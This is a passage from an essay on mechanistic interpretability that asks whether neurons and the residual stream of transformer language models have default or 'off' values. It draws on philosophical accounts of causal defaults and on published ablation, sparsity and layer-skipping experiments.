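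Early results from image classifiers gave zero some support as a default. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that ablating parts of convolutional networks to zero did significantly less damage than ablating them to their mean. The 2018 study of cumulative ablation couldn't reproduce this in general. Zero did better in networks trained with dropout, but results were mixed in networks trained with a penalty on large weights. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so later layers plausibly learn to cope with zeros. In that case, training has prepared the network for zero, even if zero rarely occurs in use.

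Results for the language model GPT-2-small look quite different. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* replaces a component's activation with the constant that least harms the model's performance on a task. Any constant, including zero, removes all of the activation's information about the current input, so if zero does more harm than the best constant, the extra harm must come from the value inserted. The paper calls this "spoofing", because later layers may respond as if they had received a different input, or one unlike any in training.

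On a task that requires completing sentences with the right name, replacing activations with the best constant caused 11.1% as much loss as replacing them with zero for the median component, and 33.0% as much as replacing them with the mean. This is strong evidence that zero is not a neutral value in GPT-2-small, but GPT-2 also fails the rest test, so the result may not carry over to bias-free models.

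The best constant is a plausible candidate for a default because it is the value that later layers come closest to processing as no information. The shift argument doesn't rule it out, since the best constant shifts with the activations. But it is defined for a particular set of inputs, so the same component can have a different best constant for each task. Menzies's normal course similarly depends on the kind of system under study.

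## Do individual neurons have an off state?

In a neuron diagram, a neuron is off whenever it isn't firing. An artificial neuron comes closest to having an off state when every input in some range gives the same output. Whether a neuron has such a range depends on its activation function.

### ReLU: a flat region at zero

A ReLU neuron outputs exactly 0 whenever its weighted input, including any bias, is negative. Raising that input from −2 to −0.1 therefore doesn't change what the rest of the network receives. This flat region is part of the neuron's equation, so it exists whatever text the model processes, which makes ReLU the strongest case for an off state. Squared ReLU, which squares the positive outputs, has the same flat region.

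Whether a neuron at rest is inside the flat region, where its output stays at 0, depends on its bias. With a bias of −0.5 and no other input, the weighted input is −0.5, so a small disturbance won't activate the neuron. With no bias and no other input, the weighted input is exactly 0, the edge of the flat region, so even the slightest positive input activates the neuron. Zero still passes the rest test in this case, because the neuron outputs 0 when all its inputs are at rest.

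### GELU and SiLU: zero as a crossing point

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, describe the common activation functions with one formula:

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-\beta x}}$$

The Swish function, x · sigmoid(βx), is SiLU when β = 1 and close to GELU when β = 1.7. As β grows, the curve approaches ReLU, and it has a flat region at zero only in that limit.

| Weighted input | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
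|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −0.0001 | −0.07 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

GELU's lowest value is about −0.17, and SiLU's is about −0.28.

A silent ReLU neuron outputs zero and is insensitive to small changes in its input. A SiLU neuron never has both properties at once. Where its output is exactly zero, raising the input by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.05. Its curve is momentarily flat at an input of about −1.28, but the output there is −0.28. Exact zero is therefore a value that the output passes through as the input changes, as a thermometer reading passes through 0 °C.

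A very negative input puts a neuron in something like an off state, because the output is close to zero and barely changes with the input. But this state has no definite boundary, so anyone counting "off" neurons has to choose a threshold.

### SwiGLU: several ways to be near zero

Most current language models use gated neurons, and according to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU is the most widely adopted gated design. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies a gate, SiLU(gate input), by a second signal, so its output is exactly zero if either the gate input or the second signal is zero.

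The last two columns below give the change in output when one of the two numbers rises by 0.1.

| Gate input | Second signal | Output | Gate input + 0.1 | Second signal + 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 5 | −0.01 | −0.001 | −0.0003 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | +0.26 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −0.22 | +0.29 |

In the first row, the gate is closed, and neither number has much influence on the output. This is the nearest thing to ReLU's off state, although the output isn't exactly zero. In the second and third rows, the output is exactly zero, but only because one of the numbers is zero, and a small change to that number changes the output. A researcher who records only the output can't distinguish these cases.

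The fourth row describes the neuron's rest state in a model without biases. In this state, the neuron is also insensitive to small changes, because it multiplies each small signal by another small signal.

### How often are neurons exactly zero?

Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that most MLP activations in trained ReLU models are zero. In T5-Base, a language model they trained on web text from the C4 dataset, about 50% of these activations were nonzero before training, as one would expect from random weights. After training, the average was about 3%, ranging from 1.1% to 12% across layers. In ViT-B16, an image model, 6.3% were nonzero after training. ViT normally uses GELU, so the researchers switched it to ReLU to count zeros, which lowered its accuracy only from 47.78% to 47.58%.

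Mirzadeh and colleagues then compared models with different activation functions on Wikipedia text. They found many zero activations in OPT, which uses ReLU, but almost none in Falcon or Llama. A more recent comparison varies only the type of neuron. In *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, Ge (2026) trained a 1.03-billion-parameter model whose experts each contain both SwiGLU and squared-ReLU neurons, which receive the same input.

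| Neurons | Activation function | Text | Exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | ReLU | C4 | About 97% |
| OPT 6.7B | ReLU | WikiText | 97% |
| Falcon 7B | GELU | WikiText | 1% |
| Llama 7B | SwiGLU | WikiText | 0% |
| Ge's model, first kind | Squared ReLU | FineWebEdu | 85.75% |
| Ge's model, second kind | SwiGLU | FineWebEdu | 0.00000118% |

The last figure amounts to roughly 660 exact zeros among 56 billion activations. So the zeros come from the shape of the activation function, not from the text or the task of predicting it. If "off" means exactly zero, a neuron in a current gated model is essentially never off.

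### How often are they nearly zero?

Many activations in gated models are small, though. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how many make no practical difference in three model families. For each token and layer, they kept just enough of the largest activations to make up a chosen share of the sum of the layer's absolute values, and set the rest to zero. They then looked for the highest proportion of zeros at which a model kept at least 99% of its accuracy, averaged over nine tasks.

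| Family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 50% (1B) | 74% (27B) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 44% (1B) | 52% (8B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 47% (0.5B) | 66% (32B) |

These figures are for neuron outputs in models before instruction tuning. After instruction tuning, the figure for the largest Gemma model rose to 84%. It also varied a good deal between tasks, so which neurons count as "effectively off" depends on the task.

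Ge ran a similar test on a version of the 1.03-billion-parameter model that has only SwiGLU neurons, 576 in each expert, and measured perplexity (lower perplexity means better predictions). Zeroing the smallest 40% of activations raised perplexity by 0.1%, from 13.970 to 13.988. Zeroing the smallest half raised it by 0.4%, and zeroing the smallest three quarters raised it by 4%.

These results show that many neurons contribute little on a given token, but not that zero is the right stand-in for a neuron's absence. Both methods set the activations closest to zero to zero, which changes them very little. Replacing −0.01 with 0 would be just as harmless if zero had no special status. To show that zero is the right stand-in, one would have to zero the large activations too, and compare the damage with that from setting them to other constants.

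### Neurons that never fire

Li and colleagues checked whether the 3% average came from a few neurons that always fire and a large majority that never do. They measured how often each neuron fired in the first layer of T5-Base, using 800 passages of 512 tokens each. About 93.5% of the neurons fired on fewer than 10% of the tokens, while a few fired on about half of them. No neuron was dead, meaning silent on every token, and the least active one fired on about 0.001% of the tokens, or about four of the 409,600. The other layers showed a similar pattern.

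Many neurons never fire during a shorter stretch of text. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about half of the neurons in OPT 6.7B stayed inactive for the first 150 tokens of a passage. If each token activated a random 3% of the neurons, only about 1% would still be inactive by then. Evidently the same neurons fire repeatedly within a passage, and different passages activate different ones.

A ReLU neuron that really is dead would have the most stable off state. The model's output would still depend on it in Hitchcock's sense, but only through nonzero values, which no ordinary input produces. "Dead" is harder to define for gated neurons because their outputs are almost never exactly zero, so a researcher has to decide how small an activation must be to count as off.

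### Training models to be sparse

Exact zeros save computation because a computer can skip any multiplication by zero, so several groups have tried to restore them. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the activation functions of trained models with ReLU, then trained the models on 30 billion more tokens. Falcon 7B went from 1% zeros to 94%, and its average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2%. Llama 7B went from 0% zeros to 62%, and its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.1%. Some of the loss may come from the extra training rather than ReLU.

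You, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spark Transformer*, built the zeros in from the start. They trained a model in the same way as Google's Gemma-2 2B, but let only about 8% of each layer's 13,824 neurons be active on any token. Each neuron first computes a score from part of its input. The layer then sets a threshold:

$$\theta = \text{mean of the scores} + 1.4 \times \text{standard deviation of the scores}$$

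If the scores follow a bell curve, about 8% of them exceed the threshold θ. The layer subtracts θ from every score and replaces negative results with zero. It then applies GELU and multiplies the output by a second signal, as in other gated neurons.

The threshold depends on the whole layer's scores, so whether one neuron outputs zero depends on the others. Suppose a neuron's score is 2 and the layer's average is 0. If the standard deviation is 1, the threshold is 1.4 and the neuron is active. If the other scores are more spread out and the standard deviation is 2, the threshold is 2.8 and the neuron outputs zero, although its own score hasn't changed. A neuron that outputs zero also slightly affects the active ones, because its score counts towards the average and the standard deviation.

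The finished model came close to Gemma-2's quality with about 40% of the computation per token. Two simpler methods, plain ReLU and a cut-off without the separate score, greatly reduced quality in shorter training runs. Ge's results are more favourable to simple methods. Among models with 152 million parameters, those with only squared-ReLU neurons reached a perplexity of 18.97, better than the 19.40 of those with only SwiGLU. The loss of quality from exact zeros therefore seems to depend on model size, activation function and training recipe, and it can be close to nothing.

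Google has released a model, Gemma 3n, with a similar mechanism. Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* documentation and the Gemma library's page *gm.nn.Gemma3n_E4B* both list a sparsity setting of 0.95 for the first 10 of its 35 layers and 0 for the other 25. With 16,384 neurons per layer, a setting of 0.95 leaves about 820 active. Szatkowski and colleagues cite the work on the Spark Transformer as the source of this design. The sparsity setting therefore gives neurons in the first 10 layers an exact zero state that neurons in the other 25 lack.

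The designer's role is even more explicit in *SGA-Sparse* (2026). The designer picks a number *k*, and the method keeps *k* of the *n* neurons in a SwiGLU layer by multiplying their outputs by a list of ones and zeros.

These zeros aren't necessarily more artificial than ReLU's. Someone also chose to put ReLU's bend at 0, and a lamp's off position is real even though an engineer designed it. The important difference is whether the model trained with the cut-off. In the Spark Transformer, later layers received exact zeros throughout training, so they could adapt to them. Szatkowski and colleagues zeroed small activations in Llama, which had been trained without that cut-off.

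OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have a different kind of zero, one in the weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains that training forces most of the weights to zero while the model keeps "some language modeling capability". *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the part of the model needed for a simple task is about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

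A weight of zero removes an arrow from the causal model. The variable at the end of that arrow then has one fewer parent, which makes its behaviour easier to trace but doesn't establish that any of its values is a default. Sparser weights did, however, indirectly lead to sparser activations in the residual stream.

### Does "usually zero" mean "zero by default"?

The lamp in a refrigerator is dark nearly all the time. But it is dark because the closed door presses a switch, and if you took the door away, the lamp would light up. A neuron can work in the same way. Let *b* be the output of an earlier neuron, and let

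$$n = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 3b)$$

If *b* is 1 on almost every token, *n* is almost always 0. But the neuron's rest value is 2, because that is the value of *n* when *b* is at rest.

In models without biases, a ReLU neuron is probably silent mainly because its inputs suppress it. Without a bias, its weighted input is negative only if the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones. Normalisation keeps the vector entering each layer at a fairly standard size, so there are always contributions to add up. Li and colleagues' formula for T5's neurons has no bias term, so a silent T5 neuron is nearly always being suppressed by its inputs.

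Zero could still be the default despite suppression. Hitchcock's principle allows deviant inputs to produce a default value, as when C's firing keeps B dormant in the preemption diagram. But because inputs can suppress a neuron to zero, we can't infer from its being at zero that nothing is acting on it.

The frequency of zeros also depends on where the designer puts the cut-off. After Mirzadeh and colleagues gave Llama 7B ReLU neurons, 62% of the activations were zero. They calculated that moving the cut-off from 0 to 1, by using ReLU(*x* − 1), would put 95% of the weighted inputs below it. A model they then trained with this function stayed very sparse and ended with about the same accuracy. If frequency determined the default, a designer could make zero more of a default by moving the cut-off.

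The fact that a neuron is usually zero also doesn't show, by itself, that the neuron detects some feature and that zero stands for the feature's absence. Li and colleagues trained ViT on images with random labels, so there was nothing meaningful to learn about which image belonged in which class, and fewer than 10% of the activations in each layer were nonzero. They also found sparse activity when they trained it on images of random pixels. They suspect that training itself causes the sparsity, and they show for a simplified model that the first training steps push activations down.

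A neuron's usual state also depends on the text. A neuron that fires on French words would be silent nearly all the time in a mostly English dataset, but it would fire constantly in a French novel, where a silent stretch would need explaining. The findings on OPT suggest that many real neurons similarly fire repeatedly in some passages and not at all in others. On Menzies's account, where the default is the normal course for the kind of system under study, the French-word neuron would have one default for English text and another for French.

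Silence can carry information too. Suppose a later neuron computes

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - n)$$

A neuron may fire fully when its input *n* is 0 and fall silent when *n* reaches 1. In that case, an input of 0 affects the rest of the network as much as any other value. The rarer a neuron's silence is, the more information it provides. If a neuron fires on half of all tokens, finding it silent provides one bit of information, the same as finding it active. If it fires on 3% of tokens, a silence provides only about 0.04 bits, while a firing provides about 5. A single silence in a sparse layer therefore provides almost no information on average, although there are thousands of them on every token.

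### Which neurons pass which tests?

The inertia test doesn't apply to MLP neurons, and the results of the other tests vary between designs. The persistence test applies to the whole network, so a neuron can only help a model pass it, by adding nothing to the residual stream when the stream is zero.

| Neuron | Rest: zero when its inputs are at rest? | Persistence: does it let a zero stream stay zero? | Normal course: usually zero? |
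|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or squared ReLU | Yes, unless its net bias is positive | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, for most neurons |
| GELU or SiLU, with a bias | Almost never | Almost never | No |
| SwiGLU, no biases | Yes | Yes | No, though often close to zero |
| Spark Transformer neuron, no biases | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design |

"Net bias" includes anything the normalisation layer adds. The Spark Transformer's entry follows from its formula. If every score is 0, the average and standard deviation are also 0, so the threshold is 0 and every neuron outputs 0.

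A ReLU neuron with a negative net bias is the best candidate for a neuron with an off state. Its output is zero at rest, stays at zero under small disturbances, and is usually zero on ordinary text. In a SwiGLU neuron without biases, no single state has all three properties. At rest, the gate input and the second signal are both 0, which doesn't happen on ordinary text. The gate does close on ordinary text, but only while other components supply a strongly negative gate input.

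## Does the residual stream have a default value?

The inertia test applies to the residual stream but not to neurons, because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it.

### The stream as an inertial variable

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write one layer of a standard transformer as two additions:

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l \qquad\qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

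Here *h<sub>l</sub>* is the stream entering layer *l*, *a<sub>l</sub>* is what the attention heads add to it, and *m<sub>l</sub>* is what the MLP adds. If both are zero, the layer leaves the stream unchanged.

This makes the stream an inertial variable in Hitchcock's sense, like velocity in Newtonian physics. Its default is Def(h<sub>l+1</sub>) = h<sub>l</sub>, and the layer's write is the deviation from it. The application to transformers is the author's own. The closest idea in the interpretability literature is the assumption that whatever a component writes to the stream stays there for the rest of the pass. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) call this "continuity" and criticise it in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*.

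The inertial reading distinguishes two interventions that both involve zeros. Suppose a stream with two entries enters a layer as (3, 1), and the layer writes (−1, 2).

| Intervention | Stream after the layer | Matching physics |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3) | – |
| Set the write to zero | (3, 1) | Newtonian: the old value persists |
| Set the stream to zero | (0, 0) | Aristotelian: everything returns to rest |

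Setting a layer's write to the residual stream to zero removes only that layer's contribution, whereas zeroing the stream itself at every token removes everything the network has computed about the text, so the output can no longer depend on the text.

The shift argument doesn't rule out the inertial default either. Suppose we add the same constant vector to the stream's value at every layer and rewrite each component to subtract that vector before reading. The network still computes the same function, but a stream of zero now corresponds to a different state. A write of zero is still a write of zero, because a write is the difference between two values of the stream and the constant cancels. Similarly, measuring from a train moving at constant velocity changes an object's measured velocity but not its acceleration.

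However, the default only lasts for one step. If a layer writes nothing, the stream is at its default, but the next layer reads it and generally writes something. This violates Hitchcock's Principle of Sufficient Reason, under which defaults alone can't produce a deviation. (A stream of zero in a model without biases is an exception.) The causal network from a write to the next value of the stream is self-contained, so the write is a token cause of that value. The network from the write to the model's final output is not self-contained, and the output depends on the write only parasitically. An object falling through a gravitational field is similar because its default is to keep its current velocity, but a force acts on it at every moment.

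### What happens when researchers skip a layer?

Skipping a layer sets the residual stream to exactly its inertial default, the value it had before that layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) skipped each layer in turn in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested them on a million tokens of text. They also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models generally kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Models with more layers were more robust, and swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

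Without the first layer, though, the models spread their probability over a great many tokens and became useless. Lad and colleagues suspect that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, and that later layers can't use a stream it hasn't processed. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers was just as damaging.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, found that Llama2-7B likewise still worked without a middle layer but not without an early one. They also altered many middle layers at once in Llama2-7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). The table orders these treatments from least to most harmful.

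| Treatment | What the stream receives |
|---|---|
| Parallel, looped three times | The average of all the middle layers' outputs, fed back in twice more |
| Random order | Every layer's write, out of order |
| Reverse order | Every layer's write, in the opposite order |
| Parallel | The average of outputs that the layers compute from the same input |
| Skip | Nothing |
| Repeat | The centre layer's write, over and over |

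Skipping middle layers did less harm than repeating one layer in their place, which suggests that an unchanged stream is a fairly neutral input for the middle layers. Skipping them was still worse than running them in the wrong order, so the skipped layers contributed something useful. Under most of these treatments, performance fell more on school maths problems than on commonsense questions.

An extra write isn't always harmful. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that running layers 18–22 of Qwen3-8B a second time, with all the other layers left in place, slightly improved its accuracy on an exam-style benchmark. Skipping or repeating a block that included layers from both before and after layer 6 made accuracy collapse, while skipping layers after layer 25 had little effect.

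Early layers aren't especially important in every kind of transformer. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) finds that in one family of vision models, the largest group of dispensable layers comes early, right after the image encoder. In most of the protein models in *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), the late layers matter least to later computation, as they do in language models, but in ESM3 the earliest layers matter least.

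Skipping a layer can be harmless because the old stream is a normal input for later layers, or because the layer's write was too small to matter, so we can't infer the first explanation from this robustness alone. Csordás and colleagues found signs of the second in Llama 3.1 70B. The stream grows rapidly with depth and the writes grow more slowly, so the size of each write relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle of the model.

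They also skipped each layer in turn on ten maths problems and measured how much every later layer's write changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely affected the layers after it, even though these late layers were about as important to the model's predictions as the early ones. The late layers seem to adjust the prediction for the current token more or less independently of each other, so removing one changes the prediction, but later layers don't pass on or amplify the change.

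Better evidence for inertia comes from comparing networks with and without residual connections. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes earlier work by Veit and colleagues, who found that image classifiers with residual connections tolerated the loss of a layer even when their training had not prepared them for it, unlike those without them. If layers replace the stream instead of adding to it, skipping a layer leaves no previous value in a usable form.

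### Writes that erase earlier writes

Continuity fails if a later component removes what an earlier one wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues found a clear case in the four-layer model GELU-4L. They measured what share of an early attention head's output was still in the residual stream at each later point. The share stayed close to 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and removed a median of 90.7% of the early head's output.

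To test whether these heads were responding to the write, the researchers hid it from the part of the heads' input that determines what they copy. The erasure nearly stopped, with a 0.91 share of the write left after that layer's attention heads, compared with 0.12 in a normal run.

This is consistent with the inertial reading, because the write stays until something acts on it, as a ball keeps rolling until friction stops it. But it affects how we calculate what would have happened without the write. Suppose a head adds 4 along some direction, and later heads write −0.9 times the value already there.

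| Method | Amount left along that direction |
|---|---|
| Normal run | 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 |
| Subtract the head's write from the final stream | 0.4 − 4 = −3.6 |
| Delete the write and rerun the later layers | 0 |

The subtraction gives a value that neither the normal run nor the rerun produces. Only the rerun counts as an intervention on the causal model, because it leaves the later equations unchanged.

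Erasure may be common. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly wrote against the direction of the existing stream, while later layers mostly reinforced it. Erasure may not show up in this measurement if a layer writes something else at the same time. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a theoretical paper, discusses erasure as a design problem. If a transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, values left over from one round can interfere with the next unless some layer resets them to 0.

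Over many layers, erasure can make the stream look less Newtonian. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) adds a vector to the stream and tracks it through later layers. The added vector shrinks exponentially, and the stream turns back towards the direction it would have had without it. On this evidence, the default over many layers is the course the stream would have taken if undisturbed, which is closer to Menzies's view than to Hitchcock's. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes the opposite possibility, where the residual connection carries a disturbance forward and the disturbance eventually grows. Whether a disturbance shrinks or grows presumably depends on the model and the direction of the disturbance.

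### Normalisation and average writes

Because of normalisation, removing a write also rescales everything else in the stream, sometimes by a lot. Suppose the stream is (3, 1) and a layer writes (0, 6), which leaves the first entry unchanged. RMSNorm divides the sum, (3, 7), by 5.39, so the next component receives a first entry of 0.56. Without the write, RMSNorm divides (3, 1) by 2.24, and the next component receives a first entry of 1.34, more than twice as large.

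A network that received the smaller stream would divide by 2.24, so the change of scale is part of what would have happened without the write. Holding the divisor at its original value would exclude this change and isolate the write's direct contribution. The change of scale matters most in early layers, where a typical write is large relative to the stream.

A more serious objection is that layers almost always write something. Suppose a layer adds 5 to some coordinate on average. On the current input, the coordinate is 2 before the layer, and the layer adds 6.

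| Candidate default | Value | Deviation of the actual value, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 8 |
| The previous value | 2 | 6 |
| The previous value plus the average write | 7 | 1 |

The last row includes the average write in the default, just as we might expect a boat with its engine off to drift downstream. The previous value is the right default for working out what the layer did to the stream. If the question is what was unusual about this input, the last row is the better choice, because most of the 6 would have been there whatever the text said.

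Experimenters choose between these according to their purpose. Lad and colleagues removed whole writes to compare deleting layers with swapping them. Csordás and colleagues wanted one token's stream to carry no information, so they replaced it with the average stream at that layer instead of zeros.

### Streams that don't simply add

Some recent models have no plain running sum. With hyper-connections, the model carries several parallel streams and mixes them at every layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) gives the update rule:

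$$x_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}\,x_l + H_{\text{post}}^{\top}\,F_l(H_{\text{pre}}\,x_l)$$

If the layer's function *F<sub>l</sub>* returns zero, the streams become H<sub>res</sub>x<sub>l</sub>, a mixture of their old values. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) attributes unstable training to the loss of exact copying, and constrains the mixing matrix H<sub>res</sub> so that its entries are never negative and every row and column sums to one.

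That constraint restores inertia for the average of the streams, but not for each stream. For example, suppose two streams hold 4 and 8, and each keeps three quarters of its own value and takes a quarter of the other's. They become 5 and 7, but their average is still 6. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a large language model that uses a modified form of this design.

Attention residuals depart further from a running sum. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer receives a weighted average of the embedding and all the earlier layers' outputs, with weights that sum to one. The inertia test doesn't apply because there is no accumulated value for a layer to leave unchanged. Zero is a poor substitute for a missing output here too, because an output of zero still gets a score of 0 and therefore a positive weight. For example, if there are only two other outputs and their scores are also 0, each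 of them gets a weight of one third. Removing the zero output would raise each of those weights to one half.

### Do the stream's coordinates mean anything?

So far the default has been a value for the whole vector. A default for each coordinate is harder to justify, because the coordinates are in principle arbitrary. If we rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the network will compute the same function. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) does this to a translation model that uses RMSNorm. Once RMSNorm's learned scales are moved into the neighbouring weights, it depends only on a vector's length, which rotation doesn't change. The rotation spread a few very large coordinates over all the others. With numbers rounded to 8 bits, the model produced garbage without the rotation and a correct translation with it.

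The result of intervening on a single coordinate depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the stream (3, 1) becomes (2.83, −1.41). Setting the first number to zero and rotating back gives (1, −1), whereas setting the first number to zero without rotating gives (0, 1). By contrast, the zero vector stays zero under rotation, and the stream's previous value and average rotate along with everything else.

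A basis is privileged if its coordinates are special in a way that arbitrary directions are not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, pointed out that the residual stream coordinates of real models are special, contrary to the theory. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding as explanations and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the size of each parameter's update separately.

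Later work supports them. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent had no privileged basis. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that rotating the starting point of a small matrix-fitting problem changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while gradient descent's solution stayed the same up to rounding error.

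Which coordinates become special seems to depend on chance in the training run. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares models that differ only in their random starting weights, up to the size of Pythia-70m, and finds that their streams are related by what looks like a random rotation. A coordinate in one model therefore doesn't correspond to the coordinate with the same number in another. If coordinates have defaults, we would have to establish them separately for each trained model, and they would result more from the Adam optimizer than from the architecture.

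### What happens when huge activations are set to zero?

The most striking special coordinates hold the "massive activations" described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In Llama2-7B, these occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages 2,557, whereas a typical entry of the stream has a magnitude of about 0.2.

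These values also barely vary with the text. Over 100 passages, the largest value had a standard deviation of 141, about 6% of its average. It appears abruptly in layer 2 and stays nearly constant until layer 30. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces such values to a few early MLPs and attributes their persistence to the stream's additive structure. These values also draw attention heads towards the tokens that carry them, a pattern called an attention sink.

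Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the network run normally. They measured perplexity on three text datasets (the table shows only WikiText) and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| Massive activations | Llama2-7B: perplexity | Accuracy | Llama2-13B: perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
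| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the massive activations, at most four numbers out of tens of thousands, ruined the model's performance. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries had no effect, so the damage depended on which entries the researchers zeroed. Replacing the massive activations with their averages also had no effect, even though it removed all the information they carried about the particular text.

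The researchers conclude that massive activations work as biases, fixed numbers that the network needs but that contain no information about the input. When they trained models with extra learned vectors in attention to serve as biases, the massive activations didn't form.

I think this is the clearest evidence that zero isn't a neutral value for the stream's coordinates. The inertia test and the normal-course test roughly agree from layer 3 to layer 30, where the previous value and the usual value are both about 2,557, but they disagree completely in layer 2. The inertial default there is the value before the layer wrote, which was still an ordinary small number, so restoring it should do about as much damage as zeroing. This may partly explain why skipping early layers is so harmful in Llama2-7B, though skipping a layer also removes everything else it writes.

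The usual value also depends on the token. Coordinate 1415 is enormous at the first token and ordinary at most others, so no single number is normal for it. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) held the three most massive coordinates at a constant, either zero or the layer's median, throughout the stream.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
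| GPT-2 small | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Holding three random coordinates constant raised the loss by at most 0.18. Li used only eight passages, and the intervention is much harsher than a single edit in one layer. But the experiment shows why an average has to be taken over the right tokens. Holding a coordinate constant across all tokens removes the difference between the first token and the rest, which later layers rely on.

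### Could a region be the default?

Perhaps we should look for more than one default value. Hitchcock allows a variable to have a set of defaults, and a ReLU neuron's off state corresponds to a range of inputs. The residual stream has something comparable. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, report that it contains large regions within which changes to the stream hardly affect the model's output, with sharp boundaries between the regions.

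They took two prompts and recorded the stream at the last token after the first layer, calling the results A and B. Then they ran the model on the first prompt with the stream replaced by a blend,

$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

and raised α from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. For unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed almost constant at first, changed abruptly around the middle, and then stayed almost constant again. For prompts that differed only in a near-synonym, it changed gradually, which the researchers take to mean that both lay in one region.

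They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The boundaries were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. Models with random weights showed no such regions. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

The blend between two unrelated prompts usually crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of neurons' gates changed sign, so the regions aren't simply groups of neurons switching on and off together. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) treats the flatness as a sign that later layers correct small errors, and notes that it is more pronounced when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement.

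If the default for a continuous variable is a region rather than a single value, we don't have to treat a change of 0.001 as a departure from it. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) uses a related idea. It represents normality with an "invariant preimage", roughly the set of situations in which the outcome doesn't respond to a candidate cause.

But we can't tell from stability alone which region is the default. A prompt about a quiet house and a prompt about a ringing telephone can each put the stream in a stable region, and neither region represents the absence of anything. The two regions are like the two positions of Gallow's switch. If we call every stable region a default, then almost every value the network produces is a default, and Hitchcock's thesis reduces to the simple theory that causation is dependence.

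We could instead combine regions with inertia and say that the stream stays in its current region by default. A write would then be a deviation only if removing it changed the output appreciably. Layer skipping tests almost exactly this. If a model makes the same prediction without a layer, the stream before that layer and the stream after it are equivalent for that prediction. On Lad and colleagues' figures, most single writes outside the first layer would not be deviations.

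That verdict has the awkward consequence that a prediction can depend on a group of writes even though none of them is a deviation. Suppose ten layers each add 1 to a coordinate that starts at 0, and the model predicts "Paris" whenever the total is at least 5. Removing any one write leaves a total of 9 and the same prediction, so none of the ten is a deviation, but removing all ten leaves 0, and the model no longer predicts "Paris".

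Hall's account handles this better, provided the model contains only the ten writes and the prediction. If we set five writes to their default of zero, the total is 5 and the prediction still holds, but it depends on each of the remaining five. By symmetry, all ten are causes. The calculation assumes that removing one write leaves the others unchanged. That is roughly true in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where skipping a layer barely altered later writes. In the first half, however, what a layer writes depends on the writes of earlier layers, and removing five writes would give the remaining layers a stream they never receive in normal use.

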